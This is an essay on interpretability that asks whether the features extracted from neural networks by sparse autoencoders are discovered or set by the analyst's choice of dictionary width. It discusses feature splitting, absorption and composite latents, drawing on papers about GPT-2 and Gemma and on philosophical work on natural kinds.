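# Are the features found in neural networks discovered or stipulated? Granularity, natural kinds and what a list of features can mean

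## What features are and why their granularity is in question

Interpretability researchers study what goes on inside trained neural networks, usually by describing it in terms of features, which are properties or variables they take the network to represent. A vision model may have a feature for curves, and a language model may have one for Arabic script. Researchers try to explain a model's behaviour by finding which features are active and what each one does, and some hope to check every feature for danger. Both projects need a list of features, but the list changes with the size of the tool used to extract it. Researchers and philosophers therefore disagree about whether features are there in the network to be discovered or are set by the analyst's choice of how finely to describe the network.

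A language model reading a sentence about a greyhound might have a feature for "dog", a feature for "greyhound", or both. "Both" is the natural answer, but then it matters which is simpler, because much of the field is looking for the simplest units. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) defines features as the fundamental units of a network's representations, the ones that do not decompose into simpler independent factors.

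"Dog" can be seen as a simpler feature than "greyhound". *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) builds on earlier work which found that a model's vector for "corgi" is the vector for "dog" plus a vector for whatever distinguishes corgis from other dogs. "Greyhound" would then be "dog" plus something extra. But Bereska and Gavves also count a feature as reducible if it is a mixture of patterns that never occur together, and "dog" seems to fit that description, since no animal is both a corgi and a greyhound (though a sentence can mention both). The extra part of "greyhound" cannot occur without the "dog" part, so the two are not independent, and it is unclear whether separating them counts as a decomposition. "Greyhound" is therefore the better candidate for a basic unit under this definition.

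### Three things the word names

Some of the confusion arises because the word "feature" has more than one meaning. It can mean a property in the world or the data, such as being a greyhound, which doesn't depend on any network. It can mean a variable the model uses, which is something in its internal activity that tracks whether the text is about greyhounds and affects what the model does next. Or it can mean a latent, which is one unit of a trained sparse autoencoder, the extraction tool described below.

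A difference in the world need not match a variable in the model, and neither need match a latent. A small model might have no variable that separates greyhounds from whippets, although the animals differ. A latent might respond to greyhounds without matching anything the model computes with. A network can also contain information it doesn't use. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Elazar and others in which how easily a property could be extracted from a model did not correlate with how important it was to the model's task.

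*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends a related distinction from the philosophy of mind, between the vehicle of a representation and its content. The vehicle is the internal component that carries the information, and the content is what the information is about. Interpretability papers use "feature" for either one, so "how many features does this model have?" might be a question about the model's components or about what those components represent, and the two answers may differ.

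Papers still use "feature" in different senses. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) uses it in the narrow technical sense, to mean a unit of the sparse autoencoder. The glossary of *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) defines a feature broadly as any component that represents a model's internals in a way humans can understand. Its examples include a direction in activation space, a unit of a sparse autoencoder and a component of a generative model of the data, so the definition covers all three meanings. The glossary separately defines an "effective feature" as a coarse and possibly composite feature that emerges at a given scale.

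In an appendix, Joshi and colleagues list the competing uses of "feature". Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer a network's computation, apply the word to individual neurons, linear directions, the dictionary elements of a sparse autoencoder (the dominant current use, they say) and the nodes of a circuit (a subnetwork that explains some behaviour). Joshi and colleagues contrast these uses with causal representation learning, a neighbouring field whose researchers assume that ground-truth factors generated the data and study when a method can recover them. They themselves define a feature purely geometrically, as a subspace of a representation. Whether that subspace means anything is a separate question that needs its own evidence.

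*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a careful early attempt to define a feature, considers three definitions without settling on one. The first is any function of the input. This seems too broad, because "cat" and "car" seem to be features, while "cat plus car" seems to be a mixture of two. The second is any property that humans find interpretable. This is too narrow, because a protein-folding model might rely on a chemical structure nobody yet understands. The third is a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Elhage and colleagues wrote the paper with this third definition in mind, but they admitted that it is slightly circular and advised against committing to any definition too early.

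Dogs illustrate a problem with the last definition. A large enough network might well dedicate a neuron to "dog", a larger one might add "greyhound", and a still larger one might add "retired racing greyhound". Unless "reliably" rules out the finer features, the definition sets no level of detail at which to stop, because "sufficiently large" has no upper limit.

### Directions and superposition

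A network turns its input into numbers, layer by layer. At a given layer those numbers form a list of length $n$, the activations, which one can picture as a point in a space of $n$ dimensions. A direction in that space is a fixed mixture of the $n$ numbers, and the distance of the point along that direction is a single quantity that may rise and fall with something recognisable. Elhage and colleagues call a representation linear if each feature $i$ has its own direction $W_i$, and if several features present at strengths $x_1, x_2, \dots$ show up as the sum $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \dots$

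Individual neurons, the obvious directions to inspect, often respond to several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. When features use almost perpendicular directions, each active feature makes several others appear faintly active. This interference stays low when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs.

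Elhage and colleagues showed this by training a tiny network to compress five invented features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important at right angles to each other and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposites. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

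Elhage and colleagues say that in this setting superposition is the model's "ground truth" and more than a useful interpretation after the fact. That seems right, but the experimenters made up the five features themselves and so knew what to look for. Nobody has such a list to check against for a real language model.

### How a sparse autoencoder makes a list

A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its job is to rebuild each activation vector as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned dictionary. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write it in two steps. The encoder takes the activations $\mathbf{x}$ and computes a value for each of $m$ latents:

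$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(W^{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}^{\text{enc}})$$

Here $W^{\text{enc}}$ is a table of learned weights, $\mathbf{b}^{\text{enc}}$ a learned offset, and $\sigma$ a function that allows no negative values and leaves most latents at zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activations:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W^{\text{dec}}\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}}$$

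Each column of $W^{\text{dec}}$ is the direction belonging to one latent, so $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is a weighted sum of the directions whose latents are active. Training adjusts the weights to make this loss small:

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}))$$

The squared error penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the function $S$ penalises using many latents at once. A common choice for $S$ is the sum of the latents' values. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the relative weight of the two penalties. Researchers then label each latent, for example as "dog", based on the texts that activate it.

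Training finds the directions, but the researcher chooses the layer to study, the text to run through the model, the form of the penalty, the value of $\lambda$, and the number of latents $m$ (the dictionary width). Some designs, including the baseline used by Muchane and colleagues, replace the penalty with a rule that keeps only the $k$ largest values, and the researcher then chooses $k$.

The loss itself does not seem to settle the dictionary's width, because more latents generally allow a better fit. Bricken and colleagues studied a layer of 512 neurons with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. They measured how much of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions survived when the rebuilt activations replaced the real ones. A dictionary of 4,096 latents kept 79 per cent of it, and one of 131,072, with a low sparsity coefficient, kept 94.5 per cent, but these figures don't indicate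 where to stop adding latents.

Sparsity also affects which units training produces. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents, one per colour or shape, could cover everything, with two active for a blue square. With nine latents, one per combination, only one would need to be active at a time. Suppose "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length one, each present at strength 1. Two separate latents and a single "blue square" latent along the diagonal can both rebuild the activation perfectly, but the two latents incur a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, while the single one incurs √2, or about 1.41. If enough latents are available, the penalty therefore favours the compound. The same calculation applies to "dog" and whatever distinguishes a greyhound from other dogs.

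That preference may not reflect the model under study. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that only the error term is directly tied to the model's behaviour, while sparsity is a proxy for interpretability. In its example, a "punctuation marks" feature splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks, leaving none for punctuation in general, even though the general category may be the one the model uses.

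Granularity is how finely a description divides its subject. "Dog" is finer than "animal", and "greyhound" is finer still. In feature splitting, several narrower latents in a larger dictionary replace one broad latent in a small dictionary.

### The argument that features are stipulated

Bricken and colleagues, who named feature splitting, also asked whether a model whose activations break down into a sparse sum of features is really built out of those features, or whether they are only "a convenient post-hoc description" that researchers apply to it. They were agnostic, but added that finding similar features in different models suggests "some existence beyond individual models". The question is still open. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists "Interpretation vs. Truth: The Ontology Question" among the field's unsolved problems.

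Splitting suggests an argument for the second answer. Call something discovered if it is there, with the boundaries it has, whatever anyone decides about how to describe it. Call it stipulated if a decision fixes those boundaries, as a law does when it makes adulthood begin at eighteen. The argument then goes:

1. Dictionaries of different widths give different lists of features, and each list is usable.
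2. Neither the data nor the model's computation favours one granularity over the others.
3. A unit whose granularity the analyst chooses is stipulated, not discovered.

Conclusion: features are stipulated.

The first two premises together leave the choice of granularity to the analyst, and the third links that choice to the conclusion. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one premise, and a different kind of evidence bears on each.

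Premise 1 is about what the tools return. "Usable" means that researchers can interpret the latents on each list and do something with them. The lists need not be equally good for every task. Leask and colleagues call the choice of dictionary size subjective and advise trying several sizes to see which suits the task. The premise would be hard to defend if the lists differed only superficially, or if all but one were useless.

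Premise 2 is the strongest claim of the three because it denies that any privileged list exists, even an undiscovered one. Bricken and colleagues conjectured instead that there is an idealised set of features, which an unlimited dictionary would return and small dictionaries summarise. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) have since given a view of that kind mathematical support. They assume that every activation vector is a sum of a few well-behaved directions and that the features occur in rich enough combinations. Under those assumptions, they prove that only one dictionary describes the activations exactly with so few features active at a time, and that any smaller exact dictionary must sometimes have at least twice as many active. They acknowledge that the theorem does not show that real models meet the assumptions, but if real models do, premise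 2 is false.

Premise 3 is philosophical, and experiments on a dictionary alone cannot settle it. Williams and colleagues doubt that networks have a single true decomposition, which puts them close to premise 2, but they do not conclude that features are unreal. A biologist chooses whether to study an ecosystem, an organism or a cell depending on her purposes, but on their account none of these levels is more real than the others. If the same is true of networks, an analyst who looks for "dog" rather than "greyhound" has chosen a level of detail, but the feature she finds may still be a discovery.

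## What changes when the dictionary gets larger

Premise 1 holds that dictionaries of different widths give different lists of features and that each list is usable. The lists do differ, but granularity is only one of the reasons. A larger dictionary can split a broad latent into narrower ones. It can also pick up information that the smaller dictionary missed, combine things that the smaller one kept apart, or keep a broad latent but leave gaps in what it covers.

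### Narrower latents and new latents

Bricken and colleagues found an early case of division. One of their dictionaries had a single latent for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as a string of ordinary characters. A larger dictionary had three, one for letters, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ASCII text. This is refinement, and anyone who wants the broad latent back can treat the three as one.

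Other latents in a large dictionary don't correspond to any broader latent in a smaller one. Leask and colleagues cite Templeton's 2024 work on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, in which a larger dictionary had latents for particular chemical elements that a smaller one did not represent. Cases like this show that the smaller list was incomplete, but they are no more reason to think that features are stipulated than seeing more stars through a bigger telescope is reason to think that astronomers stipulate stars.

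To separate the two effects, Leask and colleagues developed SAE stitching. They trained eight dictionaries on activations from one layer of the language model GPT-2 Small, starting at 768 latents and doubling up to 98,304. Each dictionary reconstructs an activation by summing the contributions of its latents, so a researcher can add a latent from one dictionary to another. If adding a latent from a larger dictionary makes a smaller one's reconstructions more accurate, the latent carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the reconstructions become less accurate, the smaller dictionary already had that information, and the sum now includes it twice.

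Testing every combination of latents would take too much computing, so they first sorted the latents by direction. For each latent in the larger dictionary, they found the closest direction in the smaller one, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. They called a latent "novel" if its best match fell below 0.7 and a "reconstruction latent" if it was above. The procedure then goes like this:

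1. Add the novel latents to the smaller dictionary one at a time.
2. Link each remaining latent in the larger dictionary to every latent in the smaller one that it matches above the threshold.
3. For each linked group, remove the members that belong to the smaller dictionary and insert the ones from the larger.

By the end, the smaller dictionary has become the larger one. Leask and colleagues did this for four doublings in size, from 768 to 12,288 latents.

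When the smallest dictionary is compared with the next larger one, 657 of the larger one's 1,536 latents (43 per cent) are novel. Between dictionaries of equal width, only 6 per cent of latents lacked a match, so chance variation in training can't explain most of the novelty. One novel latent responds to the phrase "make sure", and the nearest directions in the smaller dictionary have a similarity to it of only about 0.3. On text where this latent is active, squared error rises by 0.589 for the smaller dictionary and by 0.293 for the larger.

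Adding all the latents below the threshold cut the smaller dictionary's error by almost 10 per cent. Switching to the full larger dictionary cut it by 18 per cent (from 2.72 to 2.22), so new information seems to account for about half of the improvement. The exact split depends on the threshold, which Leask and colleagues chose after looking at which additions helped. They used 0.4 for two dictionaries trained on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Any sensible threshold would still leave some latents that are plainly new.

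The other 879 latents in the larger dictionary had close matches among the original 768. Swapping them in almost always reduced the number of latents active at once, so they describe much the same information more sparsely. These latents are the evidence for premise 1, because the two dictionaries describe that information with different units.

In an appendix, Leask and colleagues tested how well a single latent could predict labels in eight datasets, such as the sentiment of Amazon reviews. The effect of dictionary width on accuracy varied by dataset. In another test, they deleted the latents most relevant to one category and checked whether only that category became harder to recognize. Larger dictionaries tended to do worse, though the decline wasn't steady. These are small tests on one model, but they give no sign that a single width suits every task.

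### Composites

Refinement divides one broad latent into narrower ones, whereas composition merges two or more independent latents. For example, a dictionary with six latents for three colours and three shapes might replace them with nine, one for each coloured shape. The earlier "blue square" calculation showed that the sparsity penalty favours such composites.

The incentive grows with the number of attributes. Suppose there are $k$ independent attributes, each with $v$ possible values, and every value has its own perpendicular direction and a strength of 1 when present. Giving each value its own latent requires $kv$ latents, of which $k$ are active at a time, so the penalty is $k$. Giving each combination of values its own latent requires $v^k$ latents, of which only one is active at a time. Its strength must equal the length of the diagonal, which is $\sqrt{k}$ by Pythagoras' theorem,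 so the penalty is only $\sqrt{k}$.

| Attributes ($k$) | Values each ($v$) | Separate latents ($kv$) | Composite latents ($v^k$) | Penalty, separate ($k$) | Penalty, composite ($\sqrt{k}$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 10 | 30 | 1,000 | 3 | 1.73 |
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 100,000 | 5 | 2.24 |

A composite feature, such as one for blue squares, always incurs a lower sparsity penalty than separate features for "blue" and "square". But the number of possible combinations soon becomes enormous, so the width of the dictionary limits how many composites it can include. A wider dictionary has room for more of them, whether or not the model computes with those combinations. Because a composite reduces the penalty each time its combination occurs, a dictionary of medium width would probably include only the most common combinations. If so, the list of features depends partly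 on how often blue squares appear in the text the researcher happened to use.

The nine-latent list also has no latent for "blue". Someone looking for blue things has to notice that three of the latents each represent something blue. Both lists describe the data exactly, but neither is simply a finer version of the other, because "blue square" is narrower than both "blue" and "square".

Leask and colleagues saw signs of composition in the stitching experiment, where some latents in a larger dictionary closely matched several latents in the smaller one. To investigate, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the latents of another sparse autoencoder. This "meta-SAE" is trained to approximate each latent's direction as a sum of a few directions from a much smaller dictionary. For the GPT-2 dictionary of 49,152 latents, they used 2,304 meta-latents, about four of which were active for each latent.

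The "Einstein" latent decomposed into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, Germany, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. The meta-latents for "Rugby" included sport, Ireland and words starting with R. Those for the Android operating system were mobile phones, operating systems and, more surprisingly, Californian cities.

To check that such pieces made sense, Leask and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, describe each latent and each meta-latent. They then showed it the descriptions of the meta-latents active for one latent and asked it to pick that latent out of five. It was right for 73 per cent of 1,000 randomly chosen latents, against 20 per cent for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of ordinary dictionaries of similar size. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with its nearest equivalent from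 such a dictionary, the reconstruction got only slightly worse.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" concludes that the latents of large dictionaries are often not atomic. This seems right for many latents, but the meta-SAE explained only 55.47 per cent of the variance in the directions, leaving almost half unexplained. Part of the "Einstein" latent may be specific to Einstein, since a model that knows who he was has to tell him apart from other famous German scientists. The result is also about geometry, and a direction can be close to a sum of other directions without the model ever using the parts separately.

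The experiment does not identify the real atoms either, because a researcher also has to choose the number of meta-latents, and a different number would presumably give different pieces. Leask and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not find canonical units (a unique and complete set of atomic features) or the right width for a given task. They studied only two models and no very large dictionaries, and they are unsure whether canonical units exist.

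### Broad latents with gaps

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found in *A is for Absorption* that when one property implies another, a list of features often doesn't mean what its labels suggest, unlike the lists discussed so far. They studied spelling, where the right answers are easy to check. They prompted Gemma 2 2B to give the first letter of a word, and trained a linear probe (a simple classifier that uses one direction in the activations) for each of the 26 letters. They then searched Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of sparse autoencoders, for the latents that best matched each probe, using dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents.

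One latent seemed to detect words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines how many of its detections are correct with how many S-words it catches, was 0.81. But it didn't activate on the word "short"; another latent, which responds to variants of that word, activated instead.

The "short" latent points only slightly in the "starts with S" direction. Its cosine similarity with the probe is 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it is about five times as strongly active, so it contributes a similar amount of the S direction. When Chanin and colleagues set it to zero, the model's preference for the letter S fell far more than when they zeroed any other latent. When they repeated the test after removing the part of the latent along the probe's direction, the large effect disappeared. The model was evidently still using the fact that "short" starts with S, but the dictionary encoded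 that fact in the latent for the word rather than in the main latent.

They call this feature absorption, and they trace it to the sparsity penalty. Every instance of "short" starts with S, so keeping the two properties in separate latents means paying for both whenever the word appears. Let $p_{11}$ be the probability that an input has both the broad property and the narrow one, and $p_{10}$ the probability that it has only the broad one. Let $\delta$ run from 0, where the latents are separate, to 1, where the narrow latent has completely absorbed the broad direction. The reconstruction is perfect for every value of $\delta$, but the expected penalty is

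$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}$$

and this falls as $\delta$ rises. Training that minimises the penalty will therefore push towards full absorption. The proof lets the absorbing latent's direction grow longer than 1, so that the latent costs 1 when both properties are present. If every direction must have length 1, it costs √2, which is still less than 2.

Choosing the right number of latents doesn't prevent absorption. In a toy experiment, Chanin and colleagues made up four perpendicular features and trained a dictionary with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the dictionary recovered all four perfectly. When they changed one feature so that it occurred only alongside another, broader feature, the broad feature's latent switched off whenever the narrow feature was present, and the narrow feature's latent came to point in the sum of the two features' directions. A weaker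 form of absorption appeared even when the narrow feature occurred on its own 5 per cent of the time.

"A Is for Absorption" reports absorption in every dictionary tested, including hundreds of public ones and some trained for the study on small Qwen and Llama models. Absorption was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. The paper's measure probably understates how often it happens, because it counts only cases where the main latents are completely off and a single other latent clearly dominates.

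Not all of the splitting they found was harmful. In one dictionary, "starts with L" had divided into a latent for capital L and one for lower-case l, and they note that either the pair or a single latent might be more useful, depending on the context. This is ordinary refinement, like the base64 case. With absorption, a list might have a "dog" latent that activates for other breeds but not for greyhounds or corgis. That is neither a coarse description nor a fine one. The latent is still usable in a sense, but its label would mislead anyone who relied on it. Chanin and colleagues are particularly worried about latents that seem to track bias or deception, where a few missed cases could matter a lot.

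Changing the sparsity doesn't give a clean list either. In the same spelling task, the sparsest dictionaries worked best for rare letters such as Z, while dictionaries with about 30 to 50 latents active at a time worked best for others. If no single setting suits all 26 letters, it seems unlikely that one would suit everything a language model represents.

### How far splitting can go

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, found that sparse autoencoders split a distinction with only two values, which should be hard to split any further. They used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 Small should complete with "Mary". They described each sentence by three attributes: the repeated name, the other name, and which of the two comes first.

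They began by building a dictionary by hand, with one direction for each value of each attribute. Each direction was the average of the activations for all the sentences that shared that value, minus the overall average. When they edited an attribute by swapping one direction for another, the model's prediction matched the intended one more than 80 per cent of the time. A description with just two units for the order of the names was therefore good enough to control the model.

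The sparse autoencoders that Makelov and colleagues trained on the same kind of sentence didn't find those two units. In one attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text), the order of the names was spread over ten or more latents. Each latent was active on a small set of sentences. The sets overlapped little, and none had an obvious meaning. They call this over-splitting. Retraining on different data produced similar latents more often than chance would predict, so overfitting to a particular dataset can't fully explain the splitting.

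Makelov and colleagues also reproduced the effect in a toy model whose activations formed two round clouds of points. A dictionary with enough randomly placed latents achieves a lower total loss than the obvious dictionary of two latents, one for each cloud. This holds whatever the weight on the sparsity penalty, and even with unlimited data. They suggest that the two-way distinction may not be part of the sparsest description of the model's internal states, however natural it looks to people, so they do not take the result as proof that the sparse autoencoder has failed.

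With enough latents, splitting can go much further. The sentences use 216 names, so a dictionary with one latent for each value of each attribute needs 216 + 216 + 2 = 434 latents. A dictionary with one latent for every combination of values would need about 93,000, since the two names in a sentence differ. Makelov and colleagues describe this as a worst case. Researchers couldn't use such a dictionary to edit one attribute separately, because changing any attribute means replacing the latent for the whole combination.

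In the extreme case, the dictionary has one latent for every data point, and the training loss does not prevent this. If all directions have length 1 and we ignore the learned offset, the strengths of the active latents must add up to at least the length of the vector they rebuild, because a route made of several steps can't be shorter than the straight line (the triangle inequality). A latent that points at the data point achieves this minimum. So, as long as the encoder can switch on the right latent each time, no dictionary that reconstructs the data exactly has a lower penalty than one that memorises it.

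The list of features is useless at that extreme, so Premise 1 can't be true of every width. The premise requires only a range of widths whose lists are all reasonable, and the experiments on GPT-2 suggest that such a range exists.

### Changing the objective

Composites, gaps and over-splitting all result from how researchers train sparse autoencoders. Someone who thinks features are discovered can fairly reply that these are therefore faults in the tool. If a better training objective removed them, dictionaries of different widths might match much more closely, and premise 1 would lose much of its support. Two papers from 2026 try to fix the objective in different ways.

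Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, turns the meta-SAE from a diagnostic test into part of the training. A main dictionary of 20,480 latents and a meta-dictionary of 1,800 take turns to learn. The meta-dictionary tries to rebuild each of the main dictionary's directions as a sum of a few parts. The main dictionary then pays an extra penalty for latent $i$,

$$p_i = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert \mathbf{d}_i - \hat{\mathbf{d}}_i \rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

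where $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the latent's direction, $\hat{\mathbf{d}}_i$ is the meta-dictionary's attempt to rebuild it, and $\sigma^2$ controls how quickly the penalty fades as the error grows. A direction that is easy to rebuild has a penalty close to 1. Training therefore pushes latents away from combinations of shared parts.

On GPT-2 Large, the best setting reduced the average correlation between latents' activity by 7.5 per cent and raised an automated interpretability score from 0.230 to 0.248, but it also increased reconstruction error by 9.3 per cent. The score measures how well a language model can use a latent's description to tell a real example of its activity from an altered one, with 0 meaning chance and 1 meaning perfect. The improvement in interpretability is statistically clear but small, and only 51.6 per cent of the new latents scored higher than their counterparts in an ordinary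 dictionary. Results on the larger Gemma 2 9B were in the same direction, but Levinson compared the settings before those dictionaries had trained to convergence, and he calls the results only directional.

The examples are mostly further splits. A latent for "too" became one for "too hot" and another for "me too", and a latent for "let" became three. Separating two meanings of "too" seems like a gain, although both new latents had lower interpretability scores than the one they replaced. On Gemma, a latent for "cookies" split into one for food and two for web browsers. The split between food and browsers is easy to defend, but the two browser latents look like the ordinary feature splitting that makes granularity a problem. Levinson also accepts that "Einstein" may be a good use of a latent even though it can be broken into smaller pieces.

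"Atomic" here means hard to rebuild from 1,800 meta-latents. Levinson took the approximate ratio between the two dictionaries' widths from earlier work and did not test others. The researcher therefore has to choose the width of the second dictionary too, and whether a latent counts as atomic may depend on that choice.

In *C²R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem to computing the usual penalty on each input separately. They add a penalty computed across a whole batch of inputs. For each latent, it squares the activations, adds them up over the batch and takes the square root. It applies only to pairs of latents with similar directions, because applying it to all pairs would merge unrelated features.

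For example, suppose that four texts are about greyhounds and 100 are about other dogs, with every property present at strength 1. With separate latents for "dog" and for what is special about greyhounds, the ordinary penalty is 104 + 4 = 108. If the greyhound latent absorbs the "dog" direction, the penalty falls to 100 + 4√2, or about 105.7. The batch penalty is √104 + √4, or about 12.2, for the separate latents and √100 + √8, or about 12.8, for the absorbed version. Because the batch penalty is lower for separate latents, the "dog" latent can stay on for greyhounds.

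In this example, the separate latents give a lower training loss only when there are more texts about other dogs than about greyhounds. Jin and colleagues derive a more general condition and find that it held for 88.1 per cent of 4,555 pairs affected by absorption in dictionaries of 65,536 latents. They report that their method reduces splitting and absorption without making reconstruction less accurate.

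Removing gaps from a broad latent seems like a clear improvement, because the label becomes true. Removing splits is less clearly an improvement. Jin and colleagues object to dividing "mathematics" into "algebra" and "geometry" because it obscures the high-level concept that the model really uses. They may be right, but similarity between directions doesn't establish that. A model might use "mathematics" to choose a formal tone and "geometry" to predict the word "triangle", in which case merging the latents would lose information too. Chanin and colleagues were less concerned about the split between capital and lower-case L.

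Neither repair gives a reason to prefer one width over another. Levinson's experiments on GPT-2 Large use a fixed width of 20,480, and Jin and colleagues' penalty applies after the researcher has set the dictionary's width. Both repairs change which latents appear at a given width. This could rule out some bad lists, but it would not show which of the remaining good ones to prefer.

There could still be a preferred width. If a network had a finite list of features and the objective were good enough, then beyond some width the extra latents should go unused or duplicate others, and the list should stop changing. The ordinary dictionaries of Leask and colleagues did not reach that point. Each doubling still reduced the reconstruction error, by 18 per cent at first and by 6 per cent between 49,152 and 98,304 latents. But those dictionaries had the faulty objective, so the fair test would be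 to train repaired ones over a similar range of widths and see whether the lists stop changing.

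## What it would mean for features to be natural kinds

Even if the lists keep changing as dictionaries grow, the argument still needs premise 3 to infer from the analyst's choice of granularity that features are stipulated. Philosophers have long argued over a similar inference in science, where researchers also choose how finely to classify things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) defines a natural kind as a grouping that reflects the structure of the natural world rather than human interests and actions.

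Gold is a standard example of a natural kind. Every gold atom has 79 protons, and that number explains most of gold's chemical behaviour. Jade isn't a natural kind, though it looks like one, because people use the name for two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Whether a plant is a weed depends on whether somebody wants it there, so a dandelion can be a weed in a lawn and a crop in a field of salad leaves.

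A "dog" latent might track one variable that the model computes with, as "gold" names one element. Or it might respond to two unrelated internal states that happen to occur in similar texts, as "jade" names two different minerals. A label such as "dangerous feature" is more like "weed", since it sorts latents by what worries the researcher.

If a network's dog feature is a natural kind, its members are the occasions on which the network represents dogs, so the question is whether those occasions have something in common inside the network. Whether dogs themselves form a natural kind is a separate question for biologists. A language model trained on a lot of gardening advice might have a single, well-defined variable for weeds, even though weeds aren't a kind in botany. The vehicle (the internal component) would then be a natural kind, like gold, even though its content, weeds, would not be.

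### Predicting new cases

If one piece of gold conducts electricity, the next piece probably will too. Philosophers call a category projectible when its observed members are a good guide to its unobserved ones. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Natural Kinds*, realists think that kind categories help people reason because they track real similarities. "Weed" is not a very projectible category, because from the fact that a plant is a weed you can predict that someone wants it gone, but not much else.

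The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that projectibility is hard to explain. Something is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before 2030, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But if all emeralds are grue, one that nobody examines until 2031 will be blue. Everyone expects it to be green, so something other than fit with past observations must make "green" the better category to project.

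Labels for latents raise the same problem in a less contrived way. In Chanin and colleagues' spelling experiments, the S latent missed the word "short". The labels "starts with S" and "starts with S, except for 'short'" fit equally well on a sample of texts that doesn't contain that word. Anybody would naturally choose the first label, but it is wrong, and the odd-looking second label is closer to the truth.

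A latent correctly labelled "dog" should therefore have the same effects on new inputs. Suppose a researcher finds, in a thousand texts, that switching the latent off makes the model less likely to write "barked". If the latent is projectible, the same should happen in the next thousand, including texts about breeds that weren't in the sample. The researcher doesn't choose this result, even though she chose the latent and the test.

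Categories at more than one granularity can qualify as natural kinds. "Dog" supports predictions about barking for every breed, while "greyhound" supports more precise predictions about speed and racing, but for fewer animals. There's no obvious way to weigh coverage against precision.

Not every projectible property makes a natural kind, either. John Stuart Mill's example was white things, which have little in common besides being white. Positively charged things also have little else in common, even though they repel one another by a law of nature that nobody stipulated. A feature might be a single quantity that the network uses, and so be more like charge than like gold. It would then not be a kind in the strict sense, but researchers could still have discovered it.

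### Why similarity needs a weighting

W. V. Quine answered the puzzle about emeralds by saying that two green emeralds are more similar than a green one and a blue one, even if the green and blue emeralds are both grue. This raises the question of what makes things similar. Quine considered saying that one thing is more like a second than a third if it shares more properties with the second. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he saw that this works only if there are fewer properties than sets of things.

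Satosi Watanabe's "ugly duckling theorem" shows why. In this theorem, two descriptions count as one property if they are true of exactly the same objects. With only a greyhound and a whippet, there are four properties: one that neither dog has, one that only the greyhound has, one that only the whippet has, and one that both have. If a teapot replaces the whippet, there are still four properties, and the greyhound and the teapot share one. By this count, a greyhound is no more like a whippet than it is like a teapot.

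Considering all three objects together doesn't help:

| Objects that have the property | Greyhound and whippet share it | Greyhound and teapot share it | Whippet and teapot share it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | No |
| Greyhound | No | No | No |
| Whippet | No | No | No |
| Teapot | No | No | No |
| Greyhound and whippet | Yes | No | No |
| Greyhound and teapot | No | Yes | No |
| Whippet and teapot | No | No | Yes |
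| All three | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Properties in common** | **2** | **2** | **2** |

With $n$ objects there are $2^n$ properties. A property that two given objects share may or may not belong to each of the other $n-2$, so any two objects share $2^{n-2}$ properties.

The natural response is that "being a greyhound or a teapot" isn't a proper property. That seems right, but then someone has to decide which properties count, and how much, before measuring similarity.

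A sparse autoencoder has such a weighting built into its squared error, which treats two activations as similar when they are close in activation space. The model's training shaped that space, so part of the weighting comes from the model. But squared error weights every direction equally, whether or not later layers use it. A researcher who measured distance by the effect on the model's output would get different similarities, and probably some different latents.

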